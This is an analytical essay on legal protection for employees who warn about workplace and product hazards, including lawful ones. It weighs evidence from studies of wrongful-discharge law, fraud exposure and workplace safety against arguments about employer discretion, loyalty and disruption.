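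Reynolds and Reynolds complain that the courts' language is too vague for an employer to follow. Illinois judges have defined public policy as what is "right and just" and affects the state's citizens collectively, and an Oregon court wrote of dismissal for "a socially undesirable motive". Texas was more cautious, with 14 specific exceptions passed by its legislature and only one created by its judges, in *Sabine Pilot Service v. Hauck* (1985). The employer in that case fired a deckhand who had refused to pump his boat's bilges into the water after learning that it was illegal. Texas courts later confined the exception to acts that carry criminal penalties.

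An employer in Texas can check the criminal law before firing anyone, but there is no similar list of lawful hazards to consult. A judge who wanted to protect the sealant engineer would therefore have to decide how much danger is too much, using only the evidence the two sides chose to present. Morriss's doubts about judges are most convincing in cases like this.

But these doubts are about judges. A legislature can commission studies and hold hearings, and it answers to voters. His argument is therefore strong against expanding the public-policy exception but much weaker against a carefully written statute. Courts would still have to decide some questions, such as whether a particular sealant poses a "substantial and specific danger", though a legislature could give the first decision to an agency with expertise in chemicals.

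Who reviews a dismissal might matter a good deal. Moberly (2008), in *Protecting Whistleblowers by Contract*, reports that OSHA found for the worker in only 3.6 percent of the retaliation complaints it fully investigated under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. In California jury trials for wrongful discharge in 1998 and 1999, whistleblowers won 63 percent of the time. The two sets of cases are not really comparable, because weak claims often settle or fail before a jury hears them. Still, defenders of employer discretion can cite the jury verdicts as a reason for employers to worry, and critics can cite OSHA's record as a reason for workers to worry.

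The Sarbanes-Oxley figures are at least consistent with Estlund's claim that employment at will weakens the protections workers already have. She blames delay, cost and the difficulty of proof. According to Moberly, workers won only 10.7 percent of the time even when OSHA agreed that the Act covered the case. Some of those claims were no doubt bad. But the argument that existing protections make a new one unnecessary depends on the existing ones working.

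### What the exceptions have cost

In *The Costs of Wrongful-Discharge Laws*, Autor, Donohue and Schwab (2006) tried to measure how employment and wages change when courts restrict dismissal. They compared states over time, which was possible because state courts adopted the three main exceptions at different times, and Florida, Georgia and Rhode Island never adopted any. They dated each exception from the first decision that might have led lawyers to send warning letters to their clients.

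"The Costs of Wrongful-Discharge Laws" found that the implied-contract exception, which enforces an employer's implied promises of job security, reduced state employment by 0.8 to 1.7 percent. In a state with 5 million jobs, that would be 40,000 to 85,000 jobs. At first the losses fell mainly on women and less-educated workers, who change jobs often. After four to seven years they fell more on older and better-educated workers, who are the most likely to sue. The public-policy exception had no robust effect on employment or wages.

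An earlier study by Dertouzos and Karoly estimated that exceptions allowing workers to sue for full damages cut employment by 3 percent, about as much as a 10 percent tax on wages would. Another, by Miles, found no significant effect from any of the exceptions. Autor and colleagues attribute the large estimate to a statistical method that picked up regional employment trends that began before the courts acted. They attribute Miles's result to a list of cases that missed the first important decision in 20 of 94 instances.

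They attribute the difference between the two exceptions to how much each restricts employers. An implied contract can require a company to have good cause for firing anyone in its workforce. In *Toussaint v. Blue Cross & Blue Shield* (1980), for example, a dismissed worker won by pointing to a personnel handbook that promised dismissal only for just cause. The public-policy exception prohibits only a few specific reasons for firing someone. Workers who use it can win punitive damages, but courts read it narrowly and successful claims are rare.

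Legal bills seem to be a small part of the cost of wrongful-discharge law. A 1988 study of California, which Autor and colleagues cite, put the direct cost of litigation at about $100 per termination. Employers who are unsure whom they may fire can incur larger costs by changing whom they hire. Two studies found that employers used many more temporary-agency workers soon after their states adopted the implied-contract exception.

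The wage results give some support to defenders of employer discretion. If workers had valued their new security as much as it cost employers, they would probably have accepted lower pay and kept their jobs. Autor and colleagues found fewer jobs and no significant change in wages, which suggests that workers valued the security less than that or that wages were slow to adjust.

A law protecting warnings about lawful hazards would resemble the public-policy exception more than the implied-contract one. The company could still fire the engineer for poor work, because it no longer needed her, or for almost any reason other than her warning. So the study is decent evidence against the claim that any such protection must destroy many jobs.

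The evidence on the public-policy exception can't show that protecting warnings about lawful hazards would cost employers nothing. The exception mostly left those hazards out, which may be why it had so little effect on employment. A statute covering "serious dangers" would be vaguer, and Autor and colleagues think the vagueness of implied promises makes employers less certain of their risk of being sued. Statewide employment is also a blunt measure. If a protected warning delayed a product and cost its maker $10 million, the loss would matter a great deal to the company but would not show up in the state's job figures.

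A less flattering explanation for the public-policy result is that the exception cost employers little because it gave workers little protection. If Estlund is right about how often good claims fail, a stronger protection might prompt more warnings and also cost employers more. Autor and colleagues estimated the costs of these laws, so their figures leave out any disasters that protected workers helped prevent.

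### Promises that companies make themselves

If Morriss is right that employers and employees should find their own solutions, companies could promise not to punish people who raise concerns. Many already have, though only partly by choice. Moberly traces the practice to the 1970s, when companies accused of bribing foreign officials began to publish codes of conduct. Few of the early codes protected whistleblowers. From 1991, federal sentencing guidelines offered large reductions in criminal penalties to companies with effective compliance systems, and after Enron's collapse the two main American stock exchanges required every listed company to publish a code that promises no retaliation.

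On paper, corporate codes of conduct often protect more kinds of reports than the law does. Moberly examined the codes of 30 randomly chosen companies on the New York Stock Exchange. All 30 applied to every employee. Twenty-seven protected people who reported breaches of the code, which often covers ethical lapses and breaches of internal policy as well as crimes. Twenty-four required only that the report be in good faith, so even an employee who made an unreasonable mistake could qualify. A sealant maker whose code forbade the sale of unsafe products would have promised to protect the engineer for reporting the sealant internally, even though no law forbids the sealant.

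Employees can be left without legal protection when a company breaks its promise to them. Boles and colleagues give the example of "facilitating payments", small sums paid to foreign officials to speed up routine tasks such as scheduling an inspection. American federal law permits these payments, but about 80 percent of American companies forbid them. If an employee sees a colleague make such a payment and reports it, as the company has told her to, federal law does not protect her if her manager then fires her.

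She could sue on the promise itself, and sometimes this works. In *Fraser v. Fiduciary Trust*, an employee had complained to senior management that the company was not following its investment guidelines. The court dismissed his Sarbanes-Oxley claims because he had not alleged fraud on shareholders, but it let him proceed with a contract claim based on the company's anti-retaliation policy.

Other courts have been much less willing to enforce a company's code. A coal company in West Virginia had written that "no disciplinary or other retaliatory action" would follow a report under its code, but the state's supreme court treated this as an aspiration, not a contract term. A federal court in Colorado, however, enforced a code that told employees to report violations "without fear of reprisal", which is if anything less definite. An employee reading her company's code would have trouble predicting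 whether a court would enforce it.

Many employers also add disclaimers stating that the document is not a contract, and courts routinely uphold them. Boles and colleagues think contract claims based on codes are nearly hopeless, and propose that courts use promissory estoppel instead. Under this doctrine, a court can enforce a promise that someone reasonably relied on, even without a contract, if that is the only way to avoid injustice. This approach has worked at least once, in Washington State. But as Moberly had already noted, courts look for a specific promise under this doctrine too, and judges who see a code as a list of aspirations may not think it reasonable to rely on it.

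Employers have some reason to want their promises enforceable. If the law protects workers only when they report to a government agency, Boles and colleagues point out, they will go there first, and the company will have to answer officials before it has had a chance to fix the problem. A company that could bind itself to protect internal reports might hear about hazards sooner and more cheaply. But an employer that keeps the disclaimer gets credit for a generous policy while remaining free to ignore it, which may appeal more to a manager who expects bad news.

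Even an enforceable promise may not cover the report that matters most to the public. The stock-exchange rules are meant to encourage internal reporting, but the AI tester would need a promise that she could take her results to the government. A company is free to make that promise, but it has an obvious reason not to if it knows its own product poses a serious hazard that breaks no law.

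## Whether workers reveal what others miss, and whether fear silences them

Protecting the sealant engineer's job achieves little if outsiders would soon have found the danger without her, or if she would have kept quiet even with that protection. Most of the evidence on these points concerns fraud and workplace injuries, because lawsuits and safety inspections leave records that researchers can count.

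### Who exposed the large frauds

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, tried to find out who first exposed each large corporate fraud in the United States between 1996 and 2004. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits and kept those against American companies with at least $750 million in assets. They then dropped suits that judges had dismissed, suits that settled for less than $3 million, and a few other kinds, which left 216 cases. For each case they read about 800 news articles to find who set the exposure in motion. A year later they coded every case again without looking at their earlier answers. Share prices fell by about 20 percent on average in the two days around the date they picked, so they had probably found the right moment in most cases.

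The company's own managers or directors revealed 64 of the frauds. The table shows who exposed the other 152. (Short-sellers are investors who profit when a share price falls.)

| Who exposed the fraud | Cases | Share of the 152 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17.1% |
| Short-sellers | 22 | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 13.8% |
| Industry regulators and similar bodies | 20 | 13.2% |
| Press | 20 | 13.2% |
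| Auditors | 16 | 10.5% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 10 | 6.6% |
| Clients or competitors | 7 | 4.6% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3.3% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3.3% |

Employees exposed 17 percent of these frauds, more than any other group and more than the SEC, law firms and shareholders combined. This fits the weak claim about workers' knowledge, but others exposed the remaining 83 percent, which is hard to reconcile with the strong claim that nobody else could have found out.

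The employees' share could be too low. Dyck and colleagues credited the press only when a story named no other source, but they acknowledge that an employee may have secretly tipped off the reporter. They also credited only whoever came forward first, so employees who supplied the damning details a month later got no credit. The sample leaves out frauds that nobody caught and frauds that a company stopped early after its staff raised concerns privately. And since nearly all such suits settle, the 216 cases are technically only alleged frauds.

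Moberly cites a 2003 survey in which employees played a bigger role, with whistleblowers reporting roughly a third of frauds and other economic crimes against businesses. The difference is probably because the company was the victim of those crimes, and an employee who reports a colleague for stealing from the company is usually helping her managers.

Inside knowledge mattered less in the biggest fraud cases. Dyck and colleagues found that people with inside information were about 15 percentage points more likely to expose a fraud when every fraud counted equally. This advantage disappeared when they weighted each fraud by the resulting fines and settlements, and the share exposed by the press rose to 23.5 percent. They conclude that the difficulty of getting information is mainly an obstacle in smaller frauds, since journalists will work hard to investigate a large one. A defender of employer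 discretion could reasonably hope that the largest public hazards attract outside attention in the same way. But the study records who exposed each fraud first, not how much longer others would have taken.

One comparison suggests that employees know about many more frauds than they reveal. Under the False Claims Act, a private person can sue a company that has defrauded the federal government and keep 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered. These rewards are most often available in healthcare, because the government pays so many of the bills. Employees exposed 7 of the 17 healthcare frauds (41 percent) but only 19 of the 135 in other industries (14 percent). Dyck and colleagues found that neither regulation nor flatter management explained the gap.

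Seven cases is a small sample, and healthcare may differ from other industries in ways the researchers did not measure. But unless healthcare workers are three times as likely to notice fraud as other workers, many employees in other industries probably saw it and said nothing.

### Reports that stayed inside the company

The fraud figures count what employees managed to reveal, which also depends on who received their reports. Moberly's main comparison is between the telecommunications company WorldCom and the energy trader Enron. Cynthia Cooper, WorldCom's head of internal auditing, uncovered illegal accounting in 2002 and reported it directly to the board of directors. The board publicly admitted the manipulation and fired the chief financial officer, Scott Sullivan, who had allegedly organised the fraud and tried to stop her investigation.

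In August 2001, Sherron Watkins of Enron wrote to the chief executive, Kenneth Lay, warning that the company might "implode in a wave of accounting scandals". Lay asked the law firm Vinson & Elkins to investigate, although it had approved many of the transactions she complained about. One of its lawyers then assured the board's audit committee that there was no need to look further, and no director asked to see her letter.

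Other employees had complained to Enron's executives and its risk assessment group about the separate entities the company used to keep debt off its books. Those complaints never reached the board, which waived Enron's code of ethics three times to approve the conflicts of interest that the entities created. Dyck and colleagues credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* with exposing Enron. They therefore count the most famous case of blocking and filtering as a success for the press, even though Enron's staff had known for years.

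The contrast supports Moberly's case for bypassing managers, but two companies are weak evidence. Cooper ran the audit department, so she had the records and a recognised duty to examine them. Enron's directors had approved the arrangements and rarely questioned management, so they might have ignored Watkins even if she had written to them directly. Cooper's report also did not save WorldCom, which later filed what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history.

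In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports by employees at more than 1,000 publicly traded American firms. The records came from NAVEX Global, which supplies reporting systems to more than half of the Fortune 500, according to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*. Companies with more reports had fewer government fines and material lawsuits, and the amounts were lower. Lawsuits were also rarer at companies whose managers followed up on reports more often.

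This is good evidence that frequent hotline reports don't mean a company is badly run. It doesn't establish that the reports prevented lawsuits, because managers who listen to their staff will hear more from them and may also break fewer laws. Fines and lawsuits are also a poor measure of lawful hazards. The sealant company might change nothing after a hundred internal reports from its engineers and still face no fine, because it has broken no rule.

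### How many witnesses speak up

Moberly also cites Miethe and Rothschild's review of six studies, in which an average of 42 percent of employees who saw misconduct reported it. Whether that is high or low depends on how many people saw it. If ten employees witnessed the same fraud, and each independently had a 42 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that all ten would stay silent is less than 1 in 200.

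Employees who witness a hazard do not decide independently whether to report it. Moberly writes that so many Enron employees knew about the manipulated earnings that they joked about them at company parties, yet few complained. Someone who sees that forty colleagues know and none has spoken may conclude that speaking is dangerous, pointless, or not done there. The number of people who know about a hazard is therefore a poor guide to whether anyone will report it.

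The average also combines several studies and many kinds of misconduct, so a reader cannot work out the rate for any one of them. It doesn't show whether the other 58 percent were afraid, or of what. To learn whether fear of dismissal kept them quiet, researchers need a case in which how much a worker stood to lose from dismissal changed while the rest of the worker's situation stayed the same.

### When losing a job costs less

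Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) used large increases in unemployment benefits to test whether fear silences workers. Higher benefits make dismissal less costly for workers without making a factory more dangerous or teaching them anything new about it. If fear of that cost keeps workers from complaining, complaints should rise when benefits do.

When benefits were more generous, workers filed more safety complaints with the regulator about individual workplaces, and the regulator found more violations and imposed more penalties. The increase was concentrated in companies where retaliation was more likely, judging by their weaker employee relations, internal controls and monitoring. This considerably strengthens the authors' explanation, because if generous benefits merely made people more willing to complain, complaints should have risen at well-run companies too.

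The places that raised benefits may still have been changing in other ways at the same time. More complaints also lead to more inspections, and more inspections turn up more violations, even if the additional complaints are weaker on average than the old ones. The extra violations therefore show that some of the silenced complaints were worth hearing, but not that they were as good as the complaints workers were already making.

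Changes in dismissal law offer another test. In *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2022) studied the spread of the public-policy exception, which only California had in 1970 and 42 states had by 1990. They compared how injury rates changed in states that adopted the exception and in states that had not yet done so. Adoption cut workplace injury and illness rates by 11 to 13 percent. The drop appeared the following year and lasted several years. Fatal injury rates fell by 41 percent nationally between 1980 and 1994, and Johnson, Schwab and Koval attribute about 14 percent of that decline to the exception.

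This result suggests that the exception's small effect on employment wasn't just because it gave workers little protection. Protection that weak would have given employers no reason to make their workplaces safer. Johnson and colleagues also found that companies complied better with safety regulations after their state adopted the exception.

The exception protects workers who give warnings, but it also stops employers from firing workers who claim compensation for an injury, and those claims raise the employer's insurance premiums. An employer might therefore have fixed its machines because injuries had become more expensive, even if nobody had reported a hazard. Johnson and colleagues measured injuries, so they cannot say how many additional warnings the exception produced.

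They did look separately at statutes protecting compensation claims and statutes protecting whistleblowers. The compensation statutes had no detectable effect on injuries. The estimates for the whistleblower statutes pointed towards fewer injuries, but the size and statistical significance of the effect varied with the method. This is a slight reason to think that warnings mattered. A clearer finding was that statutes worked better where employers faced larger penalties for breaking them.

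Weak penalties for retaliation may also explain why unemployment benefits made any difference, since workers who doubted that the law would protect them had good reason to care about their income if they were fired. Federal law already forbade employers to punish workers for complaining to OSHA, but Johnson and colleagues point out that an employer that did so faced no fine. They cite a 1990 government report in which fewer than 10 percent of OSHA inspectors said workers could definitely complain without fear of retaliation.

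The evidence on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act is less encouraging. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 18 percent of frauds before the Act protected them in 2002 and 13 percent afterwards. Over the same period, the auditors' share rose from 6 to 24 percent, which would have lowered everyone else's share in any case. Excluding the auditors, the employees' share fell from about 20 percent to 17. The post-2002 figures rest on only five employee cases, so the study provides no evidence that the protection worked and only weak evidence that it did nothing.

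### What happened to those who spoke

Of the employees Dyck and colleagues could name, 82 percent said that after exposing the fraud they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or seen their duties change significantly. One was George Galatis, an engineer at the power company Northeast Utilities. He appeared on the cover of *Time* and received a settlement, but his co-workers shunned him, and he said that he wouldn't do it again if he had the choice.

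False Claims Act suits provide a much larger sample. In *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos traced up to 1,168 people who had filed such suits. They used information from the lawsuits, a professional networking site and background checks to study the effects on the filers' careers, finances and social lives. Van Loo reports that in a 2021 article on these suits, the same three researchers found that employers had retaliated in the vast majority of cases.

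None of these figures measures the chance that an ordinary employee will suffer for speaking up. The samples include only people who went public or to court, and an employee whose manager thanks her and fixes the problem has no reason to do either. Some of the dismissals may also have come before the exposure. Dyck and colleagues found a wrongful-dismissal suit in 29 percent of the cases with a named employee, but could not tell whether the company had fired the employee for complaining internally or the employee had exposed the fraud in revenge for being fired.

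There is also a bias in the other direction, because employees who expected the worst punishment presumably kept quiet, and those who spoke may have had less to fear. But lawyers and prospective whistleblowers see only the cases that come to light, and an engineer who has read about Galatis may be frightened even if Galatis's experience was unusual.

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied a smaller group more closely. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, which supports whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, with 43 percent in government. They recorded 58 details about each case from interviews, news reports and academic work. When information about a feature was missing, they gave a range. The low end assumes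 that none of the unclear cases had the feature, and the high end assumes that all of them did.

Employers retaliated in 57 to 67 percent of these cases, and unfairly dismissed the whistleblower in 20 to 30 percent. Speaking up damaged the careers of 43 to 57 percent of the whistleblowers and helped the careers of 17 to 30 percent. Most of them were mid-level employees or executives, and at least two-thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing.

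Half of the famous whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's study first reported to someone inside the organisation, but by their last report at least 83 percent had gone outside. Defenders of employer discretion would want workers to proceed in that order, and the pattern suggests that many went outside only after getting nowhere inside. It may also reflect how Beri and Baker chose their cases, because a worker whose employer dealt with the problem privately would be unlikely to become famous as a whistleblower.

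At least 87 percent of the people in Beri and Baker's sample seemed to have acted partly for moral reasons. At least a third also had a grudge, and at least 27 percent had a financial motive. Beri and Baker compared several people's versions of events to guard against flattering accounts, but motives are hard to establish years later from newspaper interviews. They acknowledge that the sample is also small, favours famous cases, and includes only people whose reports succeeded. They mention the colleagues who said nothing only in passing, although these are the people a new law would have to persuade.

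### Reasons for silence other than dismissal

Fear of retaliation discouraged at least 43 percent of these whistleblowers, social pressure at least 47 percent, and doubt that anyone would act on the report at least 40 percent. Too many cases were unclear to rank the three, but all were common even among people who eventually spoke.

Protection against dismissal does little about social pressure. Sussek's dissertation lists shunning by colleagues, verbal abuse and poor performance reviews among the consequences whistleblowers can face. Moberly describes a "norm of silence" among employees, and Dyck and colleagues suggest that ostracism may be one reason the Sarbanes-Oxley protections had no visible effect.

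But group norms may depend partly on the employer's power to dismiss workers. People avoid a troublemaker more readily when they think being seen with her could hurt their own prospects. If colleagues stopped expecting the company to punish her, some might stop keeping their distance. None of these studies measures how much of the social pressure would disappear, and workers who fear that a scandal will close the plant would still have reason to resent her.

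Even employees who are safe from retaliation may stay quiet if they believe that nothing will come of a report. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, say that employees often don't know about regulators' whistleblowing programmes and are unsure whether regulators will investigate. Agencies have begun to advertise their programmes in press releases for this reason. An agency can correct the belief that it won't act if that belief is mistaken, but employees are right to hold it if the agency ignores most reports.

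The evidence that fear of dismissal silences workers is fairly good. Complaints rose when losing a job became less costly, and they rose most where workers had most to fear. But how much of the silence this fear explains is unknown, so a ban on retaliation could prompt some more warnings and still leave most witnesses quiet.

### From fraud and injuries to lawful hazards

Fraud is in some ways a hard test of employees as monitors, because many other people are looking for it. Short-sellers, analysts and auditors make a living from scrutinising company finances, and they exposed 59 of the 152 frauds. Hardly anyone is paid to check whether a legal floor sealant damages lungs, unless the damage is likely to move the share price. Because fewer other people look for lawful hazards, employees might reveal a larger share of them than of frauds.

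On the other hand, insiders owe much of their advantage in detecting fraud to the fact that executives hide it on purpose. The danger of a lawful product may be recorded in a test report that the company would give to any official who asked. The healthcare figures are the least applicable to lawful hazards, because they depend on rewards paid out of money recovered from lawbreakers. The 14 percent found in other industries is a more realistic starting point, though even those employees were reporting something illegal.

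Workplace safety is closer to the case of a lawful hazard in one respect, because federal law lets workers complain to OSHA when they feel exposed to a serious hazard, as well as when they think their employer is breaking a rule. According to *How Racial Disparities Affect the Processing of Whistleblower Complaints* (2025), employee whistleblowing triggers more than half of OSHA's inspections. That is strong evidence that an agency can use what workers tell it about danger. A worker who complains also has some reason to expect an inspection. The sealant engineer, by contrast, may not know of any agency that could act on what she has found.

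Workers who complain about their own workplace also stand to benefit from the complaint. The sealant engineer, who gained only 0.5 from speaking, would report only if the chance of dismissal was below one in four. A production-line worker who breathes the fumes every day might value getting rid of them at 1.5. If she would lose as much as the engineer by being fired, she would report at any chance of dismissal below three in four. A law that reduced the chance of dismissal from certainty to one in two would lead her to complain to the agency, but the engineer would still stay silent.

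Moral motives could narrow that gap. If the engineer cares enough about strangers' lungs, speaking might be worth far more than 0.5 to her, and Beri and Baker's cases show that some people do care that much. But a legislature that used the injury studies to predict how many engineers would come forward would probably overestimate the number, unless it also gave them stronger protection than factory workers have had.

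## Whether disclosure is disloyal or disruptive

Suppose protection works and the sealant engineer comes forward. Her employer may complain that she has betrayed the company and made it harder to run. People often make these two complaints together, but they need different answers. A report can be disloyal without disrupting the company, for instance if the agency takes no action, while even a very loyal employee's report can occupy a department for a year.

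### The charge of disloyalty

In 1971 James Roche, then chairman of General Motors, complained that "the enemies of business now encourage an employee to be disloyal to the enterprise". The textbook chapter *Whistle-Blowing* quotes him as saying that these critics wanted to "create suspicion and disharmony" and to pry into a company's private affairs. His complaint combines a claim about what employees owe their employer with a prediction of disharmony, which may turn out to be wrong.

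The management writer Peter Drucker was more careful. In *The Daily Drucker* he grants that a subordinate surely has a right, and perhaps a duty, to expose a superior's misdeeds, above all illegal ones. But he calls whistleblowing "ethically quite ambiguous" under what he terms an ethics of interdependence, in which people who depend on each other have duties to each other. His concession covers misdeeds, and the engineer's manager may only have made a lawful decision that she thinks is wrong, so Drucker's doubts apply more strongly to her than to someone who reports a crime.

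The best-known legal statement of the objection is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Labor Relations Board v. Local Union No. 1229* (1953), usually called *Jefferson Standard* after the company. Technicians at a radio and television station in Charlotte, North Carolina, wanted an arbitrator to be able to review every dismissal. The company would let an arbitrator establish the facts but insisted on deciding itself whether they justified dismissal. The technicians picketed in their free time, and the company kept paying them in full.

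In August 1949, some technicians at a Charlotte television station began handing out 5,000 leaflets asking whether Charlotte was a "second-class city". According to the leaflets, the station showed no local programmes, only films up to five years old, because it lacked the right equipment. They did not mention the technicians' union or its dispute with the company. The television service was a few weeks old and losing about $10,000 a month. The company fired ten technicians, and the National Labor Relations Board ordered it to take back only the one who had played no part in the leaflets.

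The Supreme Court agreed with the Board, finding "no more elemental cause for discharge of an employee than disloyalty to his employer". The technicians had attacked decisions about finance and public relations that belonged to management, and had damaged the business the company paid them to build up. A footnote quotes a lower court's view that a worker cannot collect wages and at the same time "engage in activities to injure or destroy his employer's business".

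The nine technicians lost their case even though the Board accepted that they had not wilfully misrepresented the facts. Claiming to speak for viewers as experts hurt them, because it separated the leaflets from their labour dispute and so from the protection of the National Labor Relations Act. An engineer who warns the public about a danger to their lungs would have the same difficulty under that Act.

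Still, the old films at issue in *Jefferson Standard* endangered nobody in Charlotte. In another footnote the Court quoted the Act's statement of policy, under which neither side has a right to acts that "jeopardize the public health, safety, or interest". A judge could use that statement as a starting point for treating a warning of danger differently. The case also decided only what one labour statute protects, so it does not prevent a legislature from protecting such warnings in another statute.

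Justice Felix Frankfurter dissented, joined by two colleagues. He accepted that workers in a labour dispute could behave badly enough to deserve dismissal. But he wrote that many legitimate union tactics would look disloyal between friends, and that terms as vague as "discipline" and "loyalty" would leave too much to individual judges and encourage needless lawsuits. Defenders of employer discretion make much the same objection to letting judges decide which dangers are serious enough to involve "public policy". If that objection is sound, it also applies to letting judges decide which employees are loyal.

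### What a worker owes, and to whom

An employer who complains of disloyalty assumes that workers owe the company some loyalty. The philosopher Sissela Bok takes that loyalty seriously but does not treat it as decisive. In *Whistleblowing and Professional Responsibility*, Bok (1980) presents public disclosure as a choice between public and private good. In *The Morality of Whistle-Blowing*, she sets professionals' loyalties against their obligation to protect the public's health, privacy and welfare, and offers guidance on when they should speak out.

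According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on loyalty, disclosure breaches loyalty because organisations expect employees to settle grievances internally and not to harm the organisation by revealing certain things to outsiders. Disclosure can still be justified, even when no one has broken the law, because internal procedures often fail and the people harmed by the failure are often outsiders, who have some right to know about it.

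Other questions in the entry are whether disclosure is a last resort, whether the wrong is serious, whether the evidence would stand up in public, whether the employee's role gives her a particular duty to act, and whether speaking is likely to change anything. Good motives also matter, but more to how much praise she deserves than to whether she was right to speak. The sealant engineer's case is fairly strong on most of these points and weakest on whether speaking would change anything. If the agency has no power over sealants and won't publish a warning, she would be breaking a confidence for very little benefit.

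Ronald Duska argues that disclosure is not disloyal because employees owe their companies no loyalty. As *Loyalty in business?* (Corvino, 2002) explains, he holds that people should be loyal only where a relationship asks them to make sacrifices and expect nothing back, and that employment does not ask this. A chapter summary from Oxford University Press says that, on his view, an engineer need only weigh what she owes society against what she owes herself, given that she can expect reprisals.

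At-will employment gives some support to Duska's view that employees owe their companies no loyalty. A company that may fire an employee tomorrow for no reason is in a poor position to ask for her devotion, and a publicly traded company may have different owners, managers and products in a few years. Defenders of employer discretion praise the freedom of both sides to end the relationship, which is hard to reconcile with a strong duty of loyalty to the firm.

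But Duska's first premise is too demanding. People can be loyal to an old school or a football club without sacrificing much for it, so being paid doesn't rule out loyalty to an employer. Even if he is right that a company is the wrong sort of thing to be loyal to, the engineer may still be bound by a promise to keep the formula secret, and she may owe something to the colleagues she works with.

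The philosopher Robert Larmer argues that whistleblowing is entirely compatible with loyalty to an employer. *Whistleblowing and Employee Loyalty* (Purdy, 2019) reports his reasoning that disclosure deters wrongdoing and so protects the employer's reputation and business in the end.

Whether a warning about a lawful hazard serves the company's interest depends on how much of the damage the company will eventually pay for. Suppose that customers' expected losses without a warning about the sealant are 25, and that a warning would cost the company 10. If injured customers could later recover half of their losses in court, the company would expect to pay 12.5, so the warning would be in its interest. If they could recover only a fifth, it would expect to pay 5, and silence would be cheaper. The break-even point is 40 percent. Larmer's argument is therefore strong for companies that will have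 to pay for most of the damage and weak for those that won't, although the public needs warnings about the second group at least as much.

Another reply is that executives often confuse loyalty to the company with loyalty to themselves. Oswald (2012), an employment lawyer, recalls in *Understanding the Ethics of Whistleblowing is Key to Effective Internal Reporting* how Ernest Fitzgerald exposed cost overruns in a defence programme. A White House aide conceded that Fitzgerald was a first-rate expert but gave him "very low marks on loyalty", even though the government presumably did not want to overpay for its weapons. Oswald says that employees owe loyalty to their employer, not to their managers.

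DeMott (2021), in *Whistleblowers*, points out that under modern Delaware law, directors' duty of loyalty includes actively overseeing whether the company obeys the law. An employee who tells them about a violation is helping them do that duty, even if her manager resents it. DeMott wants company law to give internal whistleblowers a formal place in corporate governance.

Her argument separates the company's interest from its executives' well when somebody is breaking the law. It helps the sealant engineer less, because a duty to oversee compliance doesn't obviously cover a product that complies. If the directors know about the fumes and still think the sealant is worth selling, the engineer cannot easily claim to be more faithful to the company than they are. She would do better to say that her loyalty has limits. The philosopher R. E. Ewin thinks disloyalty is always a vice, but also argues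 in *Corporate Loyalty* that loyalty is not always a virtue and that ethical managers should not simply seek as much of it as they can get.

Loyalty is more useful for deciding how the engineer should report than whether she may. Oswald says that an employee who exposes fraud should cause only as much hardship as is reasonably necessary to put things right. By that standard, the engineer could tell the health agency about the fumes but should leave out the formula if the agency can assess the danger without it.

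### What a report can disrupt

After the engineer reports, she still has to sit in meetings with the people whose work she reported. They may stop sending her drafts or asking for her help. Ewin notes that loyalty can make it possible for people to trust each other. A team that has lost that trust will probably work more slowly and make more mistakes. Confidentiality protects the engineer, but it can also spread the distrust more widely, because everyone may fall under suspicion if the company cannot find out who made the report.

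Some of the disruption that seems to come from disclosure has other causes. The Stanford entry warns that an organisation under outside inquiry may lose control of its own affairs and be crippled by costs or restrictions. But an agency that discovered the fumes itself would impose the same inquiries and costs. Managers can add to the disruption by trying to find out who reported the fumes. Only the disruption added by the employee's report should count against disclosure, and in many cases that will be much less than the total.

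A subtler worry, which defenders of employer discretion could emphasize more, is that disclosure could harm frank discussion. Companies find problems by letting people speculate, as when a chemist says in a meeting that the sealant might be dangerous, though he is far from sure. If he thinks a colleague may pass his remark to an agency, he may keep quiet or raise the concern only in private, off the record. Protecting the engineer's outside report could then prevent the company from hearing several other warnings.

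Both sides argue that fear silences workers, one citing fear of dismissal and the other fear of exposure. Both may be right, and the studies of fraud and workplace injuries did not measure how freely people talk in meetings. But a law can reduce the damage to discussion by distinguishing between facts about a hazard and colleagues' opinions about it. For example, an agency needs the toxicity results, but it usually doesn't need to know which employees were worried, unless the company later claims that nobody was.

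The third harm falls on bystanders. Macey argues in *Getting the word out about fraud* that when whistleblowers bring down companies such as Enron and WorldCom, innocent employees, small suppliers, local communities and charities suffer at least as much as investors. Most investors, he says, are diversified. If the sealant company fails, someone with 1 percent of her savings in it loses at most that 1 percent, while a machine operator there may lose his whole income.

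In a fraud, much of this loss was coming anyway because the profits were false, and the longer the lie lasted, the more people took jobs or bought shares because they believed it. But the sealant is a lawful product. Its sales bring in real money and fund real wages, and the engineer's warning may end both. Her colleagues are right that they would have kept their jobs if she had said nothing.

The workers would have kept their jobs, though, because customers did not know what they were breathing. The worked example already counted the company's entire loss, and reporting still came out ahead. If lost wages make up 4 of that loss of 10, the total does not change, but a few dozen families lose income while thousands of strangers benefit. That justifies helping laid-off workers find new jobs, but it is a poor reason to let other people go on damaging their lungs.

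Macey's main argument is that reporting a company's illegal conduct to the authorities works in much the same way as trading shares on knowledge of it. He would allow some tightly regulated trading of that sort as a more credible signal. In his view, whether someone may do either depends on whether she has a rightful property interest in the information. A defender of employer discretion could therefore object that the company paid for the engineer's tests and owns the results.

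The argument that the information is the company's property seems to me harder to answer than the appeal to loyalty, because it does not depend on anybody's feelings about the firm. But one reason for recognising property in information is to reward invention, as protecting a secret formula does. If the company can also keep secret that the formula injures people, it is rewarded for hiding the injury and may be discouraged from running further tests. Its claim to the formula is therefore much stronger than its claim to conceal the danger from people who breathe the fumes.

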